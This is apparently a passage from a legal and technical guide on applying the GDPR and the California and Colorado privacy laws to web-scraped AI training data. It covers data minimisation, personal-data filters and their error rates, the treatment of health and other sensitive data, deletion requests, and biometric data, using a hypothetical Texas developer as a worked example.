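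The auditors tested the face blurring by running a second detector on 100,000 random images. They confirmed human faces in 854 images where the curators' detector had found none, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the whole dataset. Most of these faces were small and of low quality.

The images also contained personal data that was not visible in the pictures. Cameras can record where a photograph was taken in the image file. In a sample of 5,000 CommonPool images with location tags, 28.6% had precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also included a person's full name. A filter that reads only captions and visible text would miss this data.

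The résumé and face counts are lower bounds because the auditors searched mainly in English and excluded résumés whose owners they could not find online. The totals are not counts of violations, however, because some people had posted their own résumés, which may put those documents outside the US laws.

Text datasets differ widely in how many phone numbers they contain. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports phone numbers in 5.6% of the roughly 94,000 rows in its scraped dataset, and email addresses in 5.5%. Some belong to businesses, including a studio that had published its own booking number. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a training dataset of 383 billion tokens, and estimated that it contains about 278,000 real phone numbers in the usual US format. That is one for every 1.4 million tokens, or fewer than one page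 in a thousand if a page averages 1,000 tokens. The Pile includes many research papers and other documents that seldom contain phone numbers, so a developer cannot rely on either rate and has to sample its own crawl.

### Before the crawl: choosing sources

The EDPB tells developers to define precise collection criteria and make an inventory of the data they expect to find. It also says they should filter out unnecessary categories of data, such as bank transactions and location data, and exclude types of website built around such data.

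Excluding a source is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't depend on software recognising personal data. If each of the million pages in the example dataset's people-search directory has a phone number, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 50,000 in the data. Excluding the directory removes them all and does little harm to a general language model.

Excluding a list of websites works only if personal data is where the developer expects it. Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 134 came from bing.net, pinimg.com and slidesharecdn.com, which serve images of every kind. A developer that excluded every recruitment website would still have collected those 134.

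The EDPB also expects developers to leave out websites whose owners clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. This is an odd measure to list under minimisation, because an owner's objection has no bearing on whether the model needs the page. It does reduce the amount of data, however, and researchers have measured the drawbacks.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which shrank the dataset by 8%. They trained two small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the reduced set averaged 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge, against 42.5 for the model trained on the full set, so the restriction did not measurably lower these scores. But the model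 trained on the reduced set was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at spotting deliberately altered facts. Leaving out medical publishers also lowered scores on medical questions.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Switzerland, reports similar losses of data in a full-scale project. The developers applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, and lost about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file they could not retrieve, so the filter missed objections from owners whose sites had since gone offline.

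Obeying robots.txt does not remove copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with articles from the *New York Times*, which blocks AI crawlers. These made up 0.354% of the original dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Personal data spreads in the same way. The CommonPool auditors traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same name, but the crawler had taken the document from a different website.

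A crawler without an account cannot pass a login wall, so respecting one takes no effort during a new crawl. Old crawls are harder to deal with. One website that supplies 0.4% of CommonPool's entries now shows visitors a login page, and the auditors could not tell whether it already did when Common Crawl copied the site. A developer that reuses an old crawl should therefore check the current robots.txt files and login pages of the crawl's largest sources.

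The EDPB also asks developers to consider synthetic data, which is generated by software, before they collect real data. Synthetic data suits narrow tasks well. To train a tool that detects personal information, OpenAI (2026) inserted invented details into ordinary sentences, because a model can learn the form of an address without seeing anyone's real one. Synthetic data is a weaker substitute for a whole crawl. The model that generates it has usually learned from scraped text, so the privacy question moves to that model's developer, and the model cannot supply facts it never learned. The EDPB requires developers to replace real data only "where feasible" and does not indicate how much loss of quality they must accept.

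### During the crawl: filters

A pattern filter finds text in a particular format, such as three digits, then three, then four, as in a typical American phone number. The EDPB recommends pattern filters for identifiers with a recognisable format. They are fast enough to run on billions of pages, but they also flag the many other strings with the same format. A filter's recall is the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are real.

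Subramani and colleagues wrote patterns to detect email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on a network. They added rules to reject invalid area codes, placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and strings close to a book or part number. On the Pile, their filter still flagged 1.28 million strings as phone numbers, of which only about 22% were real, based on a sample checked by hand. One false match is 2147483647, the largest value that many programs can store in an ordinary integer. It has a valid area code because its first three digits are the code for Dallas. Email addresses have a more distinctive shape, and about 77% of those detections were real.

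They did not measure recall, because that would have meant reading pages on which the filter found nothing. Other researchers have measured it on text with known identifiers, and the results for older tools are poor. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, reports that Presidio found 7% of high-risk identifiers, while two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Presidio found only 2% of partial identifiers and 7% of disguised ones. The CommonPool auditors used Presidio to decide which images to inspect, which is a further reason to treat their findings as a minimum.

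Tools based on language models can use context to find names and addresses, which follow no fixed pattern, but they have usually been too slow for training datasets. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool small enough to run on a laptop, and listed preparing training data among its uses. OpenAI reported 98% recall and 94% precision on a synthetic benchmark.

Other researchers got lower scores for OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation on 32 datasets, reports scores between 0.56 and 0.86 out of 1 on the three synthetic datasets where the filter did best against its rivals. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a recall of 63% on the small test supplied with the model. Non-English addresses were the largest group of identifiers it missed, and dates caused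 nearly half of its false alarms. Newer detectors may do better. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), a new detector found 98.6% of credit card numbers at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, while two rivals found 81.5% and 70.7%.

These scores vary so much from test to test that a developer cannot use any published figure to predict how a filter will perform on its own pages. OpenAI warns against treating its own tool as a guarantee of anonymisation or legal compliance.

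Filters also damage text that contains no personal data. Apertus's developers did not filter their code and mathematics data for personal information because false alarms are common there, and they accepted that any real identifiers would remain.

### The filter applied to the example dataset

Suppose the Texas company drops the directory and crawls another million pages of news and forums, which brings the dataset back to 10 million pages. If 4% of them have a phone number, that is 400,000 pages. A filter that catches 95% of these finds 380,000 and misses 20,000. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly alters 96,000 of the 9.6 million pages without a phone number. The second row of the table shows the same filter on a crawl where phone numbers are a tenth as common.

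| Share of pages with a phone number | Pages caught | Pages missed | Pages wrongly altered | Altered pages that really had a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 380,000 | 20,000 | 96,000 | 80% |
| 0.4% | 38,000 | 2,000 | 99,600 | 28% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in both crawls, because almost no pages in either one contain a phone number. But in the second crawl, almost three in four alterations are mistakes. This helps explain why a carefully built filter was right only 22% of the time on the Pile, where phone numbers are rare.

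The company does not know what share of pages with phone numbers its filter catches until it tests a sample. If staff read 5,000 random pages, they should find about 200 with phone numbers. If the filter missed 10 of those, its miss rate is probably between 3% and 9%, so the full dataset would still have between 11,000 and 36,000 pages with a phone number. A larger sample would narrow that range. The company should have its own staff read the sample, since using outside annotators would expose the data to more people.

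The numbers a filter misses are still data the company does not need, so its minimisation is imperfect. Article 25 of the GDPR requires only appropriate measures, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. A company that measured its miss rate and then added a second filter for the worst sources would have a good answer to a regulator, but one that installed a free tool and never tested it would not.

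### After the crawl: duplicates, identifiers and deletion

Deduplication removes repeated material. Software can compare a short code computed from each page, which catches exact copies, or look for long runs of words that two pages share, which also catches pages that differ only in their menus or advertisements. Developers do this anyway because repeated text wastes training time, and the EDPB lists it among the measures against memorisation. It is a limited way to minimise data. If 30 websites carry the same biography, deduplication removes 29 copies, but the remaining one keeps the person's information in the dataset. Pages that tell the same story in different words also stay.

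When a filter finds an identifier, the developer can delete the whole page, replace the identifier with a marker or substitute an invented value. Deleting whole pages would remove 476,000 of the Texas company's 10 million pages, a fifth of them because of false alarms. The Apertus developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, which keep the surrounding sentence so that the model can still learn, for example, that an email address belongs there. Invented values make the text read more naturally, but the software has to use the same substitute for the same person throughout a document.

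Removing contact details should have very little effect on a text model's performance. Hong and colleagues report that the curators of CommonPool found similar performance in models trained on images with and without blurred faces.

Names are harder to remove. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores on standard tests before and after replacing names and similar details. Scores fell slightly on some tests and severely on one that required models to answer from supplied documents. The experiment changed the questions given to trained models, so it shows how much they rely on names when answering, but it is only weak evidence of how much a model would lose if trained without names.

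The Texas company can therefore treat its sources differently. It can remove contact details everywhere, as it promised in its stated purpose, and replace usernames on the patients' forum, because a model doesn't need them to learn how people write. It can leave the councillor's name in the news report, because the report makes little sense without it.

As with the debt forum, patients can be identified from their stories even without usernames, and a pattern filter would find nothing to match. For such material, the choice of sources matters more than any later cleaning.

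The company must also decide when to delete the data. It keeps at least two copies, the raw crawl and the cleaned dataset, and the raw crawl still contains everything the filter removed. The company should delete the raw crawl as soon as it has tested the filter. It could then no longer restore the 96,000 pages that the filter wrongly altered, but keeping the raw crawl to repair them would also mean keeping the phone numbers on 380,000 other pages. The company can still run a better filter on the cleaned dataset later to find some of the 20,000 numbers that the first one missed.

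The cleaned dataset needs a deletion or review date, as Rule 6.07 explicitly requires. "Until we no longer need it" is too vague, since a company that trains a new model every year could always claim to need the data. A better policy would require deletion a set time after an event, such as six months after the release of the model trained on the data, and a new justification for any reuse.

CommonPool's curators distributed a table of web addresses and captions instead of the images, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original site. By April 2025, about two years after the dataset's release, 21.4% of the links no longer worked. About a third of those failures were dead links, and in nearly a fifth the site refused permission. When someone takes down a photograph, later users of CommonPool do not get it, though the caption stays in the table. A company that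 stores its own copy of a crawl can get a similar effect by rechecking its links at each review and deleting the images whose links have failed, though it may lose a considerable part of the dataset every few years.

### Whether a developer can know in advance what it needs

Developers object that they cannot know which data is necessary until training has finished. Models acquire abilities that nobody planned, and the only sure way to measure what a group of pages contributes is to train one model with those pages and another without them. Hong and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty, arguing that collecting 12.8 billion items "just in case" would seem to breach the GDPR's requirement that personal data be limited to what is necessary.

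The answer to this objection is the same as under the necessity test for legitimate interest. The developer only has to justify kinds of source, and it can test those in advance on a small scale. Fan and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The exact method is to train two small models from scratch on datasets that differ only in the source under test. The other method, which needs less compute, is to continue training copies of one partly trained model, one on each dataset, and compare the results.

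The researchers used these methods to test the effect of all news publishers opting out. They removed 1,158 news sites, about 4% of the remaining tokens, and the average score on general knowledge barely moved, from 42.8 to 42.6. Scores on questions about recent and political facts did not fall either. Data from medical publishers, by contrast, clearly improved scores on medical questions. A company building a medical assistant could use results like these to show that it needs medical sites, and a regulator could use them to ask why a general chatbot needs news sites.

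The newspaper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could have learned the same facts from republished copies. A developer that removed the copies too might well find that the model performs worse. Results from small models may also not hold for much larger ones, and tests cover only the abilities someone thought to measure. The experiment also requires some of the data, though a developer can use a small sample or rely on published results.

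Periodic review under Rule 6.07 helps address the remaining uncertainty by letting a controller correct its first estimate. A developer can start with the sources it reasonably expects to need, record why, and delete those that turn out to be unnecessary. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities may justify keeping the prose on a page, but it gives little reason to keep the identifiers in it. It is no reason to keep contact details, since a general text model does not need a private individual's phone number for any capability.

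### California's decisions so far

California's regulators have applied minimisation mainly to the forms that people fill in to exercise their privacy rights. The state's privacy agency made minimisation the subject of its first enforcement advisory, issued on 2 April 2024. According to Troutman Pepper, the agency called minimisation a "foundational principle" and told businesses to apply it to every purpose for which they collect, use, retain or share personal information.

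In the advisory's first scenario, a person asks a business to stop selling information about their online activity. The business should ask for little or nothing beyond a name and should not verify the person's identity. If it sells other information, such as purchase history, it may need more to find the right record, but a driving licence would probably be excessive. In the second scenario, someone without an account asks a business to delete their data, and the business has to weigh the harm of deleting the wrong person's data against the intrusion of asking for proof. The advisory suggests that businesses ask what minimum information they need, whether they already hold enough, what harm collecting more could do, and which safeguards would reduce that harm. The last two questions closely follow regulation 7002(d), and the law firm expects the agency to ask similar questions in other contexts.

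The agency applied this approach in March 2025, when it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500. Among other violations, Honda had made people give their name, postal address, email address and phone number to opt out of the sale of their data, although it generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its records. In May 2025 the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly for demanding more information than it needed to handle privacy requests.

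Neither case concerned training data, so they do not show how California would judge the size of a crawl. They apply more directly to the opt-out list that European regulators recommend to scrapers, because a developer that opens one starts collecting personal data from people who want it to hold less. The Texas company's form should ask only for the website and username, or the address of the page, and the company should request more only if it cannot find the material. Once it has acted on a request, it should delete it, keeping only the entry that stops its crawler from collecting the same posts again.

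## Handling health data and other sensitive categories

Even a dataset limited to what its purpose requires can include facts, such as a person's illness, faith or sexual orientation, that the three laws protect more strictly than a name or address. Each law has its own list of these sensitive categories and its own rule about what a company may do with them.

### Three lists

The table compares Article 9 of the GDPR with California's and Colorado's lists of sensitive data. Part of California's list appears in Revision Legal's *California Adds “Neural Data” to Consumer Privacy Protection Act*. Colorado's list comes from the Colorado Revised Statutes and a 2025 amendment.

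| Category | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes, if a business has "collected and analyzed" it | Yes: a condition or diagnosis |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religious beliefs | Yes, with philosophical beliefs | Yes, with philosophical beliefs | Yes, religious only |
| Sex life or sexual orientation | Yes | Yes, on the same condition as health | Yes |
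| Political opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citizenship or immigration status | No | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it may serve to identify someone |
| Biometric data used for identification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural data | Not named | Yes, added in 2024 | Yes, added in 2024, if used for identification |
| Precise location | No | Yes | Yes, added in 2025 |
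| Identity numbers, account log-ins, private messages | No | Yes | No |
| Children's data | No separate category | Yes, if the business knows the person is under 16 | Yes, for a known child under 13 |

Of the three laws, only the GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive, including those revealed by a news report that names a councillor's party, and only the CCPA treats the passports and payment cards that auditors found in CommonPool as sensitive. The European Data Protection Board's draft on scraping also calls financial and location data sensitive, but only in the sense that they weigh more heavily against a developer in the balancing test. Criminal convictions come under a separate rule, Article 10 of the GDPR, which generally lets a private company process them only where EU or national law authorises it. Court reports in a news archive therefore raise much the same problem as health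 data.

Neural data comes from measuring the nervous system, for instance with a headband that records brain activity. The California Legislature's *SB 1223* (2024) added it to the state's sensitive categories a few weeks after Colorado's amendment took effect. MoFo (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that California's definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Web pages will rarely contain neural data as either state defines it.

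Colorado's addition of precise location affects scrapers much more. *Senate Bill 25-276*, an act mostly about immigration enforcement, covers data that locates a person's device to within 1,850 feet, now or in the past, including GPS coordinates. It took effect on 23 May 2025 (Colorado General Assembly, *Protect Civil Rights Immigration Status*, 2025). The coordinates that phones write into image files appear to qualify. Many people who post photographs do not know the files contain coordinates, so a developer would struggle to show that they published them intentionally, as Rule 2.02 requires. The developer should strip the location tags from every image, since a model that learns to describe scenes does not need them.

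### Prohibition, consent and a right to limit

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing data in the listed categories, and Article 9(2) sets out ten exceptions, which do not include legitimate interest. A company that passes all three tests for legitimate interest under Article 6 still may not process a stranger's diagnosis unless an exception also applies. Most of the exceptions concern settings such as employment, medical care and legal claims. Explicit consent is another exception, but a developer can rarely ask for it before scraping. The exception for research depends on EU or national legislation, and a commercial text generator would seldom qualify. The remaining option is the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

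Colorado's simpler rule requires a controller to obtain consent before processing sensitive data and, since the 2025 amendment, before selling it. Read literally, the rule bars a scraper bound by the Colorado Privacy Act from holding any sensitive data about Coloradans, because it cannot ask them first. The act's exemption for internal research might soften this, but relying on it would be as risky here as elsewhere. The exclusion of publicly available information helps scrapers far more.

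California does not prohibit businesses from using sensitive personal information by default. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* explains that, under section 1798.121, a person may tell a business to limit that use to what is necessary for the services or goods it provides. People on scraped pages seldom know that a developer holds their information, so few will make such a request. Section 1798.121(d) also exempts sensitive information that a business processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". A company that trains a model to draft and translate text is not trying to learn anything about a particular patient, so it can probably refuse a request, but a company that trains a model to detect depression from the way people write could not.

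The purpose test in regulation 7002 therefore restricts a developer in California more than the right to limit does, because it can require consent.

In 2026 the California legislature passed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive information or sharing it with third parties, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that he called the "categorical ban" a step too far. A company may still sell a web crawl that contains sensitive information, subject to the ordinary duties on sellers.

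### Health data that nobody states outright

People often reveal an illness without naming it. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with indirect disclosure in case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, the court held that publishing such information amounts to processing special categories of data.

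In October 2024 the court took a similarly broad view of health data in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). It held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

On this reading, a photo caption in which a man names his husband is sensitive, and so is a post asking which local pharmacy stocks insulin. Applied strictly, it would cover much of the social web, because a determined reader could deduce something about the health or faith of almost anyone who posts regularly. The court has not set a cut-off for text that nobody intends to analyse. A workable one is to treat a page as sensitive if an ordinary reader would infer a sensitive trait from that page alone. A regulator could reasonably want a stricter test, since the EDPB warns that a model may infer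 additional information about people by combining its training data.

Colorado regulates inferences that the controller itself makes. ZwillGen, a law firm, gives the example of a company that works out from other data that a consumer has a particular health condition. The company needs consent for this unless it meets the conditions of Rule 6.10, an exception confirmed in Rule 7.02. According to LexBlog, the draft rule required that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company delete the inference within 12 hours. The final text (*4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-6.10*) allows 24 hours. The company may not pass the inference to anyone, including its processors, or use the data for any purpose it has not disclosed.

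Under this rule, the filters that developers use to remove health data can themselves make sensitive inferences. Software that labels a page "user describes own depression" has made one, even if the company wants the label only to delete the page. A company that runs the filter on its own machines and deletes both page and label the same day meets most of the conditions, but one that sends its pages to an outside filtering service does not. The purpose is also probably not obvious to people who have never heard of the company. Still, an attorney general would have little reason to pursue a company for finding health data in order to delete it.

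In California, the words "collected and analyzed" arguably exclude a post that goes unread among ten million pages, but they clearly cover it once a company sorts the people who wrote such posts by illness. The attorney general's complaint against Healthline concerned article titles that suggested a diagnosis, which indicates that the office takes inferences seriously.

### Why Article 9 is so hard for a scraper

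The Court of Justice has narrowly interpreted the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, arose after Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining, without users' consent, their Facebook accounts with records of what they did on other websites. The court held that visiting a website about an illness does not make the visit public. What a person enters on a site is manifestly public only if they meant, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make it accessible to the general public. If the site offers privacy settings, they must have chosen the public one with full knowledge of what it does.

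A later case involved the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation it had obtained elsewhere. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes this as a restrictive interpretation of the exception.

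The text a crawler collects does not show whether the author of a post meant to make it public. Some patients on an open forum know that anyone can find their posts through a search engine, while others believe that only fellow patients read them. A post about someone else's illness cannot qualify for the exception, which requires the person who is ill to have made the information public.

Under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the controller is trying to obtain such data, so a scraper cannot defend itself by saying that it wanted only examples of ordinary prose. When a controller collects sensitive and other data as a block and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies.

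Suppose the Texas company leaves out the patients' forum and still has 10 million pages, of which 1% mention the health of an identifiable person. A filter that catches 95% of those 100,000 pages would miss 5,000. Under a strict reading of the judgment, collecting all 10 million pages would be unlawful because of those 5,000, or even because of a single one. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), an article by a privacy professional, concludes that a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

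The company can reasonably reply that a crawler fetches pages one at a time, so software can examine each page before adding it to the dataset. If the pages are separable, the prohibition covers only the 5,000. But the software must copy a page before examining it, and the company cannot separate pages its filter fails to recognise. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a controller often cannot tell with reasonable certainty whether it is collecting special categories of data until it has done so.

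### The Cologne court's answer

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had to address Article 9 before allowing Meta to train on its users' public posts. It applied the exception for data made public to what users post about themselves. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports the court's reasoning that someone who posts in a public account must realise that anybody can read the post and search engines can find it.

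The exception could not cover posts about other people, such as a user's account of a friend's cancer. For these posts, the court held that the prohibition needs "activation", meaning that it takes effect only when the friend asks for the information to be removed from the post or the training data. The judges were not certain of this and indicated that they would refer the question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

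Freshfields (2025), a law firm, found the judgment convincing. The holding on users' own posts is defensible, at least for platforms with clear privacy settings. The activation theory is weaker, because Article 9 prohibits processing from the start and does not mention a request. The theory also gives almost no protection to someone who does not know that a friend has written about them. A scraper that relied on it would depend on a point the judges had doubts about.

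### The EDPB's four conditions

The activation theory resembles a ruling about search engines. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 24 September 2019), four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names. The pages concerned matters such as a criminal conviction and a past role in the Church of Scientology. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks.

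In its draft on scraping, the European Data Protection Board considers that this ruling can also matter for AI training. It warns that the ruling is not a general exemption, and sets four conditions:

- the processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- the processing of special categories is only incidental and residual, meaning that the controller does not intend it and it occurs despite measures to prevent it;
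- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and to what extent, the data includes special categories, and so to prevent their collection;
- the controller takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the dissemination of such data.

The last condition requires work at every stage. Before the crawl, the developer should set precise collection criteria, filter out special categories and exclude types of website that by their nature contain them. After collection, it should delete any such data as soon as it is identified. During development, it should prevent people from extracting the data from the model, test the model against current privacy attacks and filter its outputs. Once the system is in use, the developer or whoever runs it should monitor the outputs constantly and act immediately if special categories appear, for example by tightening the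 filter or blocking certain prompts. In the longer term, the board wants controllers to consider "unlearning", altering a trained model so that it loses specific data.

The developer must be able to demonstrate all this, check regularly that the measures work, and replace them as better techniques become available. A company that installed a filter and never sampled its results would not meet these duties, even if the filter worked well.

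### Whether a model developer resembles a search engine

The board does not explain which similarities with a search engine are relevant, so a developer cannot know in advance whether it meets the first condition.

Search engines and developers of text generators collect data in similar ways. Both use software to copy pages that other people wrote, and neither can read them all. A text generator may intrude less on privacy, because a model usually cannot recall a private individual whom its training data mentions once. A search on someone's name produces a list of pages about that person, which was the harm in *GC and Others*.

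The comparison between search engines and AI developers weakens after collection. A search engine can remove a link within minutes of a request, which is why the Court of Justice could limit the operator's duty to acting on requests. The EDPB says that a developer cannot easily delete one person's data from a trained model. The court also gave weight to the public's freedom to find information, and let an operator keep a link to sensitive data where that freedom strictly required it. That freedom does not require a language model to contain a stranger's medical history.

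A developer also has more control than a search engine. It decides which pages to train on, and it may hold them for months before training starts. A search engine would be useless if it dropped every page mentioning an illness, but a language model would still work without those pages. Since the court tied the operator's duties to its powers and capabilities, a developer should have greater duties than a search engine. The board's draft is consistent with this, because it requires filtering before any request arrives, which the court did not require of Google.

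The comparison with a search engine is therefore strong enough to excuse a few thousand pages that a well-tested filter missed, but weak for pages the developer could have recognised. It is strongest for a chatbot that searches the live web to answer a question, because that function is a search engine.

### The Council's proposed exception

The European Commission proposed a more direct solution, a new Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. According to ztfr.eu, developers would have to avoid collecting such data, erase any they found, and, if erasure took disproportionate effort, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

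The Council narrowed this text so that the exception would cover only data that remains incidentally and residually. A developer could keep such data only if erasing it were impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and would have to check its safeguards regularly and document them throughout the system's life. Cornelißen describes a similar duty in the position of October 2026, under which a company that finds sensitive data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

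These duties are close to those in the EDPB's draft, but the developer would not have to show that it resembles a search engine. Under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a leftover item of sensitive data can bring the whole dataset under the prohibition, but this should not happen if the exception covers that item.

ztfr.eu objects that "disproportionate effort" has no definition and that nobody has explained how to erase data from a trained model. Deleting a page from a dataset is easy, so the dispute will be about models. If developers can always say that erasure from a model is impossible, the exception will in practice require only output filters. The exception is not yet law, and a developer that follows the EDPB's draft would already be doing most of what the Council proposes.

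### What remains in California and Colorado

California and Colorado both exclude publicly available information from personal data, so their rules on sensitive data do not cover patients' open posts about their own illnesses. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, does not protect these posts either, because it covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, not forums.

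Posts about other people are the largest group that remains. In Colorado, a mother's post about her adult son's schizophrenia is still his sensitive data, and a developer bound by the act has to leave it out of the training data because it cannot get his consent first. In California, the post may fall under the exclusion for information he disclosed to her. Pages behind a login, leaked patient lists and the coordinates in image files also remain.

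Inferences from public posts are harder to classify. According to ZwillGen, Colorado's definition covers inferences that a controller draws from personal data, and a patient's own public posts are not personal data. A company could therefore argue that it may infer anything from them. But someone who writes about tiredness and blood tests has not published the conclusion that they have leukaemia, and a regulator could treat that conclusion as new personal data. A developer that only trains a text model has little need to rely on the company's argument.

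### The patients' forum

The Texas company should leave the patients' forum out of its dataset. In the EU, it could not call the forum's health data incidental, because the forum exists for people to discuss their illnesses and its name probably makes that clear. Including it would therefore fail the EDPB's second and third conditions, and for the same reason the Council's exception would not help.

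The best argument for keeping the forum relies on the Cologne judgment. Registered patients chose to post on an open site, and the company could remove posts about other people on request. To use this argument, the company would have to check what the forum told its members about visibility, then separate patients' posts about themselves from posts about relatives. Its classifier would miss some posts about relatives, leaving in health data about people who had published nothing. The company has revenue of $10 million a year and could be fined up to €20 million, which is a large risk to take for a small part of its data.

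The GDPR covers only the forum's members who are in the EU, because the company has no establishment there. A company that could reliably identify those members could keep the posts that Americans wrote about themselves, but this is seldom practical because usernames rarely show where someone lives.

Some of the website can stay, including the posting rules, a glossary of drug names and general articles on treatment, since these don't reveal anything about a person's health. If the model needs medical knowledge, medical publishers are a better source than patients.

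The company may keep a news report that names a councillor's party, because standing for election under a party's name makes that political opinion manifestly public. It should remove a report that the councillor is having chemotherapy, unless the councillor announced the treatment. If a general forum has a separate health board, the company can exclude that board by its web address.

The health data that then remains is incidental, such as when a member of a motoring forum mentions his diabetes while asking about his driving licence. The company should run a health filter over the whole crawl, then have staff read a random sample of 5,000 of the pages left. If 1% of pages originally mentioned someone's health and the filter caught 95% of them, the sample should contain two or three such pages. If staff find 25, about 50,000 are still in the crawl, so the filter caught only half and the company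 should improve it before training.

### When a post turns up after training

The EDPB expects a controller to delete special categories of data on request if the request gives a plausible indication that the data belongs to one of those categories. Suppose that after the model's release, a woman in Lyon writes to the company because the training data includes a gardening forum post in which her brother described her epilepsy and gave her full name. Her letter and the address of the page are enough. Asking for a medical certificate would only give the company more health data about her.

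The company should delete the post from its dataset and from any copies its contractors hold, and look for other pages that quote it. It should also record the page's address so that its next crawl skips it. It then has to find out whether the model can reproduce the post. Staff can prompt the model many times with the post's opening words, and separately ask it about her. If an answer mentions her epilepsy, the company has to block it immediately.

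A filter that blocks answers linking her name to epilepsy needs some record of both, so the company would still be storing the fact it had promised to delete. It can reduce the problem by storing a code computed from the sentence rather than the sentence itself, but this catches only exact copies. Blocking every answer that names her requires less information, but also blocks harmless answers about people who share her name. The board does not demand that a developer retrain its model at once, but the company should at least train the next version without the post.

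If the woman lived in California and the company were subject to the CCPA, her right to deletion would have been much weaker until recently. It covered only information that a business had collected from the person, so it did not cover scraped data. SB 923, signed in 2026, extends the right to information collected about her, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit adds that the business may keep a record, limited to the minimum data necessary, to make sure that the information stays deleted, which would cover the list of pages to skip. California's definition of personal information extends to AI systems that can output it, so deleting the file would probably not be enough if the company's model still reproduced the post.

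Colorado's right to deletion already covers data "concerning" a person, whatever its source. Under *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-4.06*, the company may de-identify the post instead of erasing it, need not erase it from archives and backups, and must instruct its processors to delete their copies. Erasing a personal story is usually easier than de-identifying it.

If the woman had described her own epilepsy on the same open forum, both state laws would treat the post as publicly available, and the company could refuse her request. In the EU she could still object to the processing, and the company would have to show compelling grounds for keeping her medical history. A company training a general text model is very unlikely to have such grounds.

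## Handling faces, voices and other biometric data

The Texas company can easily leave out a patients' forum, but faces are harder to avoid because they appear all over the web, in news pictures and on club pages as well as in the photo album. A recognisable face is personal data under the GDPR. All three laws add stricter duties for biometric data, which broadly means measurements of someone's body or behaviour that can identify them. They differ on when a photograph or recording becomes biometric data.

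### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Face-recognition software measures a face and converts the measurements into a list of numbers, known as a template, faceprint or facial vector. Two photographs of the same person produce similar numbers, so a computer can match them without the person's name. A voiceprint is the equivalent for a person's speech.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. The regulation's preamble confirms that photographs meet this definition only when somebody processes them by technical means that allow identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, so a company could hold templates that are biometric data without breaching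 that article if it does not use them to identify anybody. It would still need a lawful ground for processing them.

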